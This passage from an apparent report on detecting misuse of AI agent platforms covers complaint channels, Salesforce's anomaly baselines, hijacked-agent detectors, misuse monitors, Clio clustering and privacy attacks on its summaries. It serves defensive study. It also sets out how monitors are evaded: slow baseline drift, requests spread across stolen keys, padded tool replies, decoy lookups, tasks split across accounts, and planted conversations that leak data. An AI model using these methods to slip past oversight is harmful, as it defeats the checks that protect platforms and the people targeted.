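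Blocklists are a blunt way to achieve this, because they also block mail from honest customers who share an address with a spammer. A courier or text-message service could put similar pressure on agent platforms by slowing requests from platforms that attract many complaints. It would first need a reliable way to tell which platform a request came from.

### What other online services rely on

Companies outside email also depend on complaints. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services about methods that work when the provider can't, or doesn't, open users' files and messages at will. User reports are one such method because the provider sees only what somebody chooses to show it. The survey went to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations between April and June 2021. Pfefferkorn analysed answers from 13 people at 11 organisations,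 whose services ranged from a site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with about 2 billion.

All 13 respondents said their services used abuse reports. Nine used metadata, and nine scanned content automatically. Pfefferkorn asked which of these three methods was most useful for each of 12 kinds of abuse. User reports came first for nine of them, including harassment, hate speech and phishing. For images of child sexual abuse, automated scanning got seven votes and user reports got two. The three methods tied for spam, with three votes each.

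The votes were opinions, mostly from senior staff at companies where Pfefferkorn or a supervisor had contacts, and the survey didn't define "most useful". Some margins were also tiny. For phishing, the category closest to the customs-fee scam, user reports won by five votes to four, but among the nine respondents whose services scanned content, scanning won by four votes to two. The survey is therefore good evidence that large services find complaints worth collecting, but weak evidence that complaints work better than scanning against fraud.

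Reports also contain many errors. Pfefferkorn cites a Twitter trial of misinformation reporting in which only about 10% of user reports were actionable. Twelve of the 13 respondents had a reporting tool inside their own service, where the person complaining could find it, but an agent's target is outside the platform and has no such tool.

### Proving what an encrypted message said

A service that can't read its users' messages also has trouble checking a complaint, because the person complaining could have invented or altered the message. Facebook addressed this in 2016 with message franking for encrypted chats in Messenger. It relies on a keyed hash, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Changing one letter of the message changes the code.

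1. The sender's app picks a random key and calculates a keyed hash of the message. It encrypts the key together with the message but leaves the hash readable.
2. The service can't read the message, but it can see the hash. Using a secret key of its own, it calculates a second hash from the first one, the sender's identity and the time. It passes both hashes to the recipient.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks the first hash. If the hash is wrong, the app discards the message, because the recipient would have no way to report it.
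4. To complain, the recipient sends the service the message, the sender's random key and both hashes. The service repeats the calculations. If the results match, that sender sent exactly those words at that time.

The service learns the content of this one message and doesn't have to store any others. It can confirm that the sender sent the message, which prevents both false denials and fabricated reports. This only works if the details of the encryption are right. In 2018 cryptographers found that a sender could exploit a weakness in Facebook's system to send an abusive attachment that the recipient couldn't report.

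Message franking proves only that somebody sent a given message. It can't show whether a text about a parcel and a customs fee is a scam or a real notice from a courier.

### A complaint channel for agents

An agent platform could combine the feedback loop, DKIM and message franking. Suppose the customs-fee agent asks a text-message service to send a text. The platform would attach a signed label with the following parts:

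- The platform's name and an address for complaints. Benecke (2023), in *Complaint Feedback Loop Address Header*, describes an experimental email header that lets a sender specify such an address.
- A code that only the platform can match to a customer and an agent.
- A keyed hash of the text, the recipient's number and the time. This is simpler than message franking between two users because the platform handles the text on its way out and can calculate the hash itself.

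Ordinary text messages have no hidden header, so the text-message service would store the label in its delivery records. The target would report the text to their mobile carrier, as Americans can already do by forwarding spam texts to 7726, a number the main carriers share. The carrier would pass the report to the text-message service, which would find the label and forward both to the platform. The target wouldn't need to know that an agent was involved.

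The report itself could resemble the one for email:

| | Email | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the message or its header | the message, booking or request that the target received |
| Type of complaint | abuse, fraud, virus or other | deception, unwanted contact, intrusion or other |
| Link to the host | sending server or signing domain | the platform's signature |
| Link to the customer | message number or customer label | the code in the label |

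This would work even if the platform had promised to discard all text, because it would need to keep only its secret key and the list that matches codes to customers. The target, who is free to share the text, would supply it, and the platform could use the hash to confirm that it was genuine. The check would fail if the text-message service had altered the wording, for example by adding an opt-out line, so the platform would need to calculate the hash from the final version.

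If the platform gave a customer the same code everywhere, outside companies could combine their records and track the customer's business. If the code changed with every action, only the platform could tell which customer was attracting complaints, and a text-message service would have to trust the platform to act. Google tells senders not to use a label that is unique to each message, because it couldn't calculate a complaint rate from such a label. The platform could give each outside company its own lasting code for a customer. The text-message service could then count complaints about that customer, but it couldn't use the code to match its records with the courier's.

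Unlike an email service provider, the platform shouldn't forward complaints to the customer automatically. A fraudster would learn which targets had become suspicious and could avoid or threaten them.

### Where complaints fail

People who are completely deceived don't complain. In a mass scam, recipients who recognise the deception can protect those who don't. If 80 of the 40,000 people who receive the customs-fee text report it, the platform can act even if the 100 people who paid never realise what happened. A scam written for one person has no other recipients who could report it. Complaint rates therefore measure annoyance better than harm, and may be higher for a tiresome newsletter than for a skilled fraud.

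In the dating-app case, some users suspected they were talking to a bot, but the studio owned the app and could have removed any label before the messages reached them. The label is reliable only when an independent company delivers the agent's messages or carries out its requests. In a customer's own app, the platform would depend on users to find its abuse address themselves.

People can also use complaints to harm an honest customer. Shafranovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a false report to provoke an automatic response. Requiring a valid label would stop people who had never dealt with the agent, but a competitor could collect real labels by chatting with an honest shop's agent. If the agent has 1,000 conversations a month, a competitor with ten phones can produce a complaint rate of 1%, ten times the level at which Amazon starts a review. The platform could give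 less weight to complaints from people who contacted the agent first, and look for links among complainants as it does among customers. Giving those complaints less weight would protect the honest shop, but it would also weaken complaints from people who contacted a fake shop and were cheated.

Some misuse has no recipient. An agent that writes spyware or searches for suppliers of military parts may never send anything that an outsider would find suspicious. A company that harvests a model's answers harms only the platform. The victim of a break-in may find traces in a server log, but if the attacker sent the requests through another machine, the traces won't include a label identifying their origin. In these cases, the platform has to start from its own records of what the agent did.

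## Detecting abuse from records of what agents do

A platform's records of tool calls cover every agent, including those nobody has complained about, and software can analyse these records without reading prompts. The most detailed public example comes from Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets businesses build agents that work with their sales and customer records.

### Salesforce's system for Agentforce

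Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), two security data scientists at Salesforce, described the system in a March conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. Agentforce receives about 1.8 million prompts a day. The system reads none of them and produces fewer than 30 alerts a day for security staff to investigate. The fullest written account is a set of notes with the same title, which somebody compiled from a transcript of the talk. According to the notes, Salesforce monitors 55,000 customer organisations, and more than 12,000 agents are active each day. The notes are second-hand, and they are the main source for those two figures and for the details of the design.

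Salesforce regards prompts as its customers' data and does not inspect them to detect abuse. It also can't write a single description of a well-behaved agent, because each customer builds its own. The system therefore learns what each agent normally does and raises an alert when the agent departs from it. Another reason Rittinghouse and Huang concentrated on actions is that a harmless-sounding prompt can lead an agent to fetch data it shouldn't touch, which a filter that checks only the conversation would miss.

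The system's inputs describe how an agent uses the customer's database:

- how often the agent calls the database in a session
- what share of the available data it reads, which distinguishes looking up one record from copying them all
- how rarely agents use the fields it reads, and whether those fields hold personal information

For example, the honest furniture shop's agent normally looks up one order at a time and reads a name, an address and a delivery date. If it suddenly read every buyer's date of birth, all these inputs would change at once.

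The system compares each session with statistical baselines of normal behaviour for the person using the agent, the agent itself, and the whole organisation. Security teams have long kept baselines for people. Baselines for agents tend to cause fewer false alarms, because an agent built for one job varies less than a person does. The organisation's baseline helps show whether a change in one agent's activity is part of a wider pattern. For example, a busy agent is weak evidence of misuse if all of a retailer's agents are busy in the week before Christmas.

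An alert's priority depends on how far the session departs from all three baselines together. The baselines describe much of the same activity, so a session can depart from all three for one innocent reason. For example, if a new employee at a small shop asks the agent to export every order for the accountant, the employee, the agent and the shop all depart from normal. A companion set of notes, *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, calls a departure from all three "statistically near-impossible by chance", which would be true if the baselines were independent.

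The team abandoned two earlier designs. The first scored the complexity of database queries, because the team expected thieves to write complicated ones. But the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected how an agent worked and revealed little about what its user wanted. Simple counts, such as the number of calls and the use of sensitive fields, gave better results for much less effort. The second design combined several tables of metadata to give each query more context. This was slow, and switching to a single table cut the model's retraining time by two-thirds.

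Rittinghouse and Huang also chose a simple scoring method, although a more complex one might have been more accurate. A language model explains each alert in plain English, and they wanted the explanation to match the real reason for the alert.

The system runs in overnight batches, so an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the activity. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they run and to stop the most extreme ones automatically. Before it does that for customers, an internal team will attack the system to test it. At the time of the talk, Salesforce was still working on a way to record whether each alert had been correct.

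### How to score a deviation

A common way to measure a departure from normal is the z-score:

z = (new value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the values usually vary around their average. Suppose an agent reads 200 records a session on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and then reads 1,000 in one session:

z = (1,000 − 200) ÷ 50 = 16

A session of 250 records would score only 1, which is unremarkable. If the agent's sessions varied more, with a standard deviation of 400, even the session of 1,000 records would score only 2. A theft is therefore easier to hide in the records of an agent whose sessions vary widely.

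Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers who want to analyse their own logs, works through an invented case about an employee who is leaving for another company. The employee's account reads an average of 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. One day it reads 4,151, a z-score of 111. The account also switches from viewing the employee's own contacts to viewing everyone's, makes 11 requests in under a minute, and opens a type of record it has never used. The guide suggests combining these four findings into one weighted score, so that staff receive one alert instead of four.

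If the number of records per session followed a bell curve and any score above 3 triggered an alert, about one normal session in 740 would trigger one by chance. With 12,000 agents each running one session a day, that would be about 16 false alerts daily. Real activity surges at the end of a quarter or when somebody changes jobs, so the true number would probably be higher. Raising the threshold to 5 would remove many of these alerts, but the agent in the example could then read 450 records in a session without triggering an alert.

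Very regular agents cause a different problem. If an agent reads exactly 200 records every night, the standard deviation of its nightly count is zero, so the score can't be calculated by dividing by it. The sample code in Salesforce's guide instead gives such an account a score of 0, however many records it reads. The guide's other checks, such as the one for new types of record, might still catch a theft.

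A thief can avoid a high score by slowly increasing how much an agent reads. Salesforce updates its baselines every day, so if the agent reads 2% more each day, its average rises too. After 81 days the agent would be reading five times as much as before. But if its standard deviation started at a quarter of its average, a typical day's reading would still be only about one standard deviation above the average for the previous 30 days. Comparing the agent with its behaviour three months earlier would expose the change, but would also flag honest businesses that had grown.

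### What the alert count leaves out

The notes on the talk describe the result as a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 60,000 to 1, which is the number of prompts divided by the number of alerts. This measures how much the system filtered out, but not whether it filtered out the right things. Choosing 30 sessions at random every day would give the same ratio. The number of alerts is also partly the team's choice, because the team can raise the threshold until it has as many alerts as it can handle. According to the notes, one of the speakers recommended tuning the model towards a target number of alerts.

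Precision and recall can't be calculated from an alert count alone. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 active agents are abusive, the same rate as in the earlier example, and the system raises 30 alerts about 30 different agents. If the alerts include all 12 abusive agents, recall is 100% and precision is 40%. If they include only one, recall is 8% and precision is 3%. The published figures are consistent with both cases, and no public account of the system gives a detection rate on known abuse.

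Judging from the figures, some baselines probably also rest on little data. Even if every active agent belonged to a different organisation, roughly three-quarters of the 55,000 organisations would have no active agent on a given day. If an agent runs twice a month, it takes a long time to learn what is normal for it.

### Measured results from research

Researchers have measured precision and recall for similar detectors, though on test data and mostly for hijacked agents. They often use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attack than to a randomly chosen harmless session. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

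Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much worse a detector performs without the content of tool calls. The main test used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.64 with only the tool names, the length of each reply and a numerical fingerprint of each input, and 0.917 when it could use the text of the inputs and replies. Most of the attacks changed what went into a tool or what came back, but not which tools the agent used, so they left few traces in the metadata. An attack that made an agent copy a whole database would have been easier to find from metadata.

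The metadata detector scored much higher, at 0.898, when Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both the training and test data. It had apparently memorised which tools went with each task. A platform that tests its detector on agents it was trained on could easily overestimate its performance in the same way.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined the effect of rare attacks in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained several detectors on a collection of computer-generated sessions and calculated how often an alert would be right if 2% of sessions were attacks. These three used no text:

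| What the detector used | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measures of behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus how often each tool was used | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| The ten measures, plus the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |

If 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would still raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, its precision, the share of alerts that are true, would fall to 0.4%. At the 2% rate, precision ranged from 3.9% when all the harmless sessions were ones that the benchmark included as hard cases to 11.7% when none were.

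New tools also caused false alarms, which matters on a platform where customers keep adding their own. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, the false-alarm rate of the detector that used the order of calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, because it had not been trained to handle unknown tools. Hiding some names at random during training largely fixed this.

The detectors also failed on a second collection of sessions, where their AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The study found that the detectors relied heavily on the length of the tools' replies, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the second detector's recall from 77% to 3%, and the third's to zero. The researchers checked only the detectors' scores, not whether the longer attacks still fooled the agents.

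One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both collections. It uses a language model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the second collection, but at a 2% attack rate only about 10% of its alerts would be correct with one language model, and 32% with another. It also needs access to content, specifically the request and the tool inputs. It would be a poor test for customer misuse because it checks whether the agent is pursuing a goal that the user didn't set, and the customs-fee agent does exactly what its user asked.

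### A stolen key

A baseline detects change, so it should work best when somebody takes over an honest customer's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes such a case. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, broke into several companies and took their keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website.

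Anthropic's account of the case doesn't describe how the key's owner normally used it, but suppose the owner's customer-service agent makes 2,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 300, and the thieves add 3,000. The z-score on the first full day would be 10. Even with a 24-hour delay, the platform could call the owner on the second or third day, and the owner could replace the key. That would prevent most of the three weeks of misuse.

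A system that reports the next day wouldn't prevent all the harm. In another breach by the same group, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access, before such a system would have reported it.

The platform also has to keep the thieves' requests out of its baseline. Salesforce allows 14 days for learning a new agent's behaviour. If nobody noticed the theft for three weeks and the baseline kept updating, those requests would start to look normal.

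Thieves can also spread their requests across several stolen keys, as the hacktivist who rotated among keys did. If the 3,000 extra requests were split evenly among 20 keys with the same normal use as the one in the example, each key would receive 150 extra requests, a z-score of only 0.5. The platform would then have to notice something else the new requests had in common, such as an unfamiliar network or a new kind of task.

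### Fraud from the first day

A customer who is fraudulent from the start never departs from its own baseline. Suppose the owner of the sham furniture shop sends 500 customs-fee texts a day from one account. Once the platform has set a baseline for the agent, its average is 500 texts a day, so another day of 500 gives a z-score of zero. But the honest shop gets a very high score when it has to recall a dangerous cot.

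The fraudster may not have to wait, because 80 accounts can send all 40,000 texts on the first day, before any of the agents has a baseline. The notes on Salesforce's system warn that alerts will be unreliable for the first 14 days of an agent's life, and advise security teams not to show them to analysts without saying they are unreliable. This caution is sensible when most new agents belong to honest businesses, but it leaves two weeks in which a short scam can begin and end. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* points out that no published study has established how long the warm-up period should be.

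Salesforce's inputs aren't designed for this kind of fraud either. They measure how an agent reads the customer's data, which helps detect a thief or a disloyal employee, but a fraudulent customer doesn't need to steal its own records. To detect the customs-fee scam, a platform would need to measure how many strangers the agent contacts, how many of them reply, and how many messages fail.

The dating-app network is harder to detect because its personas exchanged a modest number of messages with people who had joined willingly. If the studio's traffic was steady, it would have looked like that of a stable, successful product when compared with a baseline.

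### Comparing customers with one another

When a new agent has no history, a platform can compare it with the agents of similar customers. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), a talk about a trial system, described a version of this method. The system used more than 30 measures of each agent's behaviour, including its data access, the wording of its database queries and its use of IP addresses. It also used scores from automated filters that check text for planted instructions and abusive language. These scores are derived from content, even if no person read it.

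Huang grouped the agents with k-means, which treats each agent's measurements as a point and starts with a set number of centres. It assigns each agent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its agents, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Agents that remain far from every centre are unusual, and the platform can examine them first.

Suppose 200 honest furniture shops have agents that send an average of 1.5 texts for every order they look up. A fraudster's new agent that sends 500 texts and looks up no orders stands out on its first day, but the fraudster can bring it to the average by adding about 333 meaningless lookups. Honest shops with unusual businesses will also stand out, and they have no reason to disguise their activity.

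The choice of comparison group matters just as much. A fraudster who registers as a debt collector will be compared with businesses that often text people who don't want to hear from them. Grouping customers by what they do, instead of what they say they do, is circular because the behavior being checked also determines the group. Salesforce's guide suggests sorting users by their activity into normal users, heavy users, administrators and automated accounts. An account that has always read too much data would be grouped with the heavy users and look normal among them.

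Copies can also defeat k-means. If 80 of the platform's agents run the same scam, the method may place a centre in the middle of them, and each would then be too close to its group's average to look like an outlier. The platform should therefore look for tight groups of new accounts as well as for outliers. To find those groups, it can use the methods for finding accounts with the same operator.

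### Fixed rules and cloud threat detection

Fixed rules need no history. In its guide, Salesforce recommends them for anything that must be stopped immediately, because some of its anomaly alerts take hours. When a user tries to view too many records, for example, a rule can block the user or require a second proof of identity.

An agent platform could write rules about risky combinations of tools. One rule might pause any new agent that can upload a list of phone numbers, send texts and create payment links, but has no connection to an order database. Suppose 9 of the 12 abusive agents match this rule, along with 60 of the 11,988 honest ones. Precision is then 9 ÷ 69, or 13%. By the earlier calculation, pausing the texts for an hour requires a precision of 2.4% and closing the accounts requires 71%, so a match justifies only the pause.

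The 60 honest customers might include sports clubs that collect membership fees and charities that ask for donations. The rule would affect them every time they set up an agent, unless the platform kept a record that it had cleared them. Fraudsters can avoid the rule by hosting the payment page elsewhere. They can also create cheap test accounts to find out which combinations the platform allows, although limits on new accounts make this slower.

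Rules work better when they flag activity that is almost never part of an agent's job. Cloud companies already use many such rules. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for agents that run on its servers. Most look for signs of a break-in, such as programs that search for passwords, scan other machines for openings, copy databases outside the organisation or give an outsider remote control.

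One detector looks for cryptocurrency mining, in which somebody uses the rented computer to earn digital coins. Mining software commonly communicates through a protocol called Stratum, which an ordinary agent, such as one that handles deliveries, does not need. Google can therefore recognise mining from an agent's first day, without knowing anything about the customer's business.

To find these signs, a monitoring program collects information about the processes, scripts and libraries that run alongside the agent. Google analyses this information in memory and keeps it only if the analysis finds an incident. This helps protect private data, but the monitoring still examines content, because language-analysis software reads the code in the agent's scripts. Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

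Google built the service to protect its customers, which limits its value against a dishonest one. The alerts appear in the customer's own security console, so a customer who is the attacker can see which activity Google noticed. Google also assumes the customer is innocent when it explains the alerts. If a malicious program was part of the agent's original software, Google suggests in the overview that an intruder may have tampered with the customer's development process. A platform that wanted to catch customer misuse would need to send a copy of such alerts to its own staff and also consider that the customer may have put the program there.

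None of these detectors would respond to the customs-fee scam, which uses an ordinary text-message service in the ordinary way.

### Checking an agent against the customer's business

A platform can also examine an agent before it does anything, because its configuration shows what it can do. Software companies offer such checks, but mainly to find mistakes. Microsoft's (2026) guide to securing agents built with Copilot Studio describes ten common errors and how to search for them. They include agents that anyone can use without logging in, agents shared with too many people, and agents with more access than they need. Microsoft says most of these begin as well-intentioned choices. A fraudster's agent could pass every check, since a careful fraudster would also restrict who can use it.

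The platform would look for fraud by comparing the agent's configuration with the business the customer described at signup. A furniture shop's delivery agent should be connected to orders and to a courier. If it has only a text-message service and a list of 40,000 phone numbers, someone should find out why. The platform can make this comparison from the agent's list of tools and triggers, without reading its instructions.

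The weakness is that the customer wrote both descriptions. A fraudster can connect an empty order database in a few minutes and label it "Orders". The platform can check the connected accounts themselves instead of their labels. A courier account with three years of bookings in the shop's name is much harder to fake than a database with the right title. But a legitimate shop that opened last week has no such history either, so a missing history is a reason to keep sending limits low rather than to refuse the customer.

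Small businesses also change what they do without telling their software suppliers. A furniture shop may start running a neighbour's charity appeal or selling event tickets. When an agent's activity doesn't match the customer's stated business, the platform should ask the customer why. An honest customer can usually answer with an invoice or a link to a website. A fraudster may also have an answer ready, but will have to fabricate evidence to support it.

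This check would have found nothing in the dating-app case if the studio had described its business as a companion app. In that case, a platform would also have had to compare the agents' activity with the app's public advertising, which it could read without opening any conversations.

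## Analysing content without human readers

Records of tool calls would show that the furniture fraudster's agents sent 40,000 text messages, but not that the messages demanded a fake customs fee. A platform that has promised not to read its customers' text can still have software analyse it.

A promise that nobody reads the text can only apply to the company's staff, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it. The customer therefore needs to know what the software keeps and who can look at it. One system may keep only a score, while another may send the whole session to an employee when the score is high.

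Whether employees can read conversations can also depend on why the company is analysing them. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio, its summarising tool, to study general usage. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

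### Scoring one request at a time

A classifier can score each request as it arrives, and the platform can then discard the text, as zero data retention (ZDR) requires. The classifier can catch a request that is harmful by itself, but it is much less reliable when a customer spreads a harmful task over many harmless-looking requests.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared a monitor that was given one message at a time with one that was given the whole conversation up to that point. Their collection of about 6,200 agent transcripts includes harmful tasks split into 3 to 13 requests. They adjusted each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The single-message monitor caught 78% of the split tasks, and the whole-conversation monitor caught 96%.

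Both monitors would raise far too many false alarms on a real platform. At the earlier examples' base rate of 12 in 12,000, each would have a precision below 1%.

The monitors also tended to flag divided tasks too early. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first alert came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor's first alert fell in that window in only half of the harmful transcripts, and for the monitor that caught 96% of them, the figure was 17%. An early alert can still be useful, but a reviewer who opens the session at that point may find only innocent-looking preparation.

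Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the task became harmful. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A platform looking for dishonest customers might disagree, since the customer had made the harmful request.

One language model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, so the rates on real traffic could be quite different. The researchers also warn that a good score is not evidence of how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

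### Tasks spread over several accounts

Analysing a whole conversation doesn't help if the rest of the task is in an account that belongs, or appears to belong, to someone else. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used cybersecurity exercises to test a monitor that saw one session at a time. It caught nearly all the tasks that were divided up within a single session, but only about 20% of those divided across several accounts.

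They then built a monitor that retains information across sessions. An ordinary classifier scores each request, and another model converts the session's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system groups sessions with similar embeddings, whichever accounts they come from. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines its sessions together. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

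The researchers compared the two monitors on attacks mixed with harmless traffic, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | with memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | one session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
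| 100 | with memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory helps but doesn't solve the problem. In a test stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400. A real platform may have a thousand or more harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage of memory shrank as harmless traffic grew. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that divided tasks could often get past a monitor that tracked requests across conversations.

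Memory did have one unexpected benefit, in that the monitor got better at recognising attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules as examples accumulated. People making these attempts tended to reuse similar requests in different sessions.

This reduces privacy because the platform has to keep suspicious text and compare it across customers, which ZDR rules out. If the platform kept only the scores, it might see that one account often comes close to the threshold, but not that five accounts are working on parts of the same attack.

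### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier needs a description of the abuse it is looking for. Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, developed at Anthropic, instead groups similar conversations and describes each group, so it can reveal a scam that nobody had thought to look for. Suppose a platform ran it on the customs-fee agents' sessions:

1. **Extract attributes.** Clio calculates simple facts about each conversation, such as its length. A small language model adds others, including a short summary of the request, and has instructions to leave out private details. Here the summary might be "The user wants text messages asking people to pay a small fee for a parcel."
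2. **Embed.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding.
3. **Cluster.** The k-means method groups nearby embeddings, often into thousands of clusters.
4. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, such as "Write parcel notices that request small payments". It too has instructions to omit private details.
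6. **Audit.** A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

Clio then groups the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. The figure was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because the model tended to avoid discussing them.

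### What Clio has found

Clio has found several kinds of coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it could connect those from some of these operations even when their wording varied too much for a search for matching text.

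In each case, authorised staff investigated a lead from Clio. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts for appearing in a suspicious cluster, which could include innocent customers.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and it keeps the links between clusters and accounts. These changes let staff act on what they find, but they remove much of the protection that Anthropic advertises for general research. The main remaining protection is control over which employees can see the results.

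Clio can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate conversations for signs of harm and compared the ratings with Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster. The classifiers wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs, programmers asking about networks, and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit material. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both make.

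The descriptions can mislead analysts too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even in ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that in general research, analysts can't check a description by reading the conversations behind it.

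Coverage of hosted agents is also limited. Anthropic runs safety analyses on some traffic from customers who build their own products on Claude, but it excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

### Whether the summaries leak

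Summaries can expose private information even if nobody reads the original conversations. Anthropic's own test of 5,000 conversations found no private details in the final clusters. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Before publishing the results, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified none, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

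In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who can add conversations to the data. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real chatbot conversations from a public collection, plus synthetic conversations about patients' illnesses. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. To learn the disease, the attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the patient's and to make the summarising model include the disease in the cluster's description.

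The researchers repeated the attack on 100 synthetic patients, using models from four families to run Clio. The attacker could decline to guess when the summaries gave no clear answer:

| Models running Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

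Without Clio's output, a language model that had to guess the disease from the same facts was right for only 22% of patients.

Attacks were less successful on larger collections. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% in a collection of 1,000 conversations to 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Across the four model families, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a patient's disease, and the model used for the privacy audit flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible privacy rating, often on the grounds that an age or a symptom was too general to identify anyone.

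Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but extremely difficult to exploit, because an attacker wouldn't know when researchers would sample conversations or what they would ask about them. The planted text would also have to be selected in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or somebody the researcher knows, might have inside knowledge of a study. They add that the Imperial team's audit didn't test this.

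Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, each has a 0.25% chance of selection, so the study probably won't include the victim's. In the main experiments, the attacker planted 49 conversations, just enough to form a cluster of 50 with the victim's. To get 49 into this sample, the attacker would have to plant about 19,600. The experiments therefore show that Clio's design can't guarantee privacy, but they don't show that strangers can easily extract a particular person's secrets from Anthropic's published data.

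The same weakness matters for detecting abuse. The attacker's text influenced what the summarising model wrote, and a dishonest customer also writes much of the text that the platform summarises. A reassuring description is therefore weak evidence that a cluster is harmless.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for a simpler kind of leak. It used 3,000 synthetic conversations, many containing planted "canaries" such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. The system grouped the conversations and published a summary of each group, and Mehta searched the summaries for exact copies of the canaries.

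When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked, because each summary quoted very little. But a leak from almost every cluster is a serious failure for a system meant to publish no personal details.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to remove text that looked like contact details. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the removal rules included patterns designed to match the canaries. The rules wouldn't catch a description such as "the only dentist in the village", and the test wouldn't count it as a leak. Summaries that don't quote conversations, like Clio's, should also leak fewer exact strings even without these measures.

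### A formal guarantee

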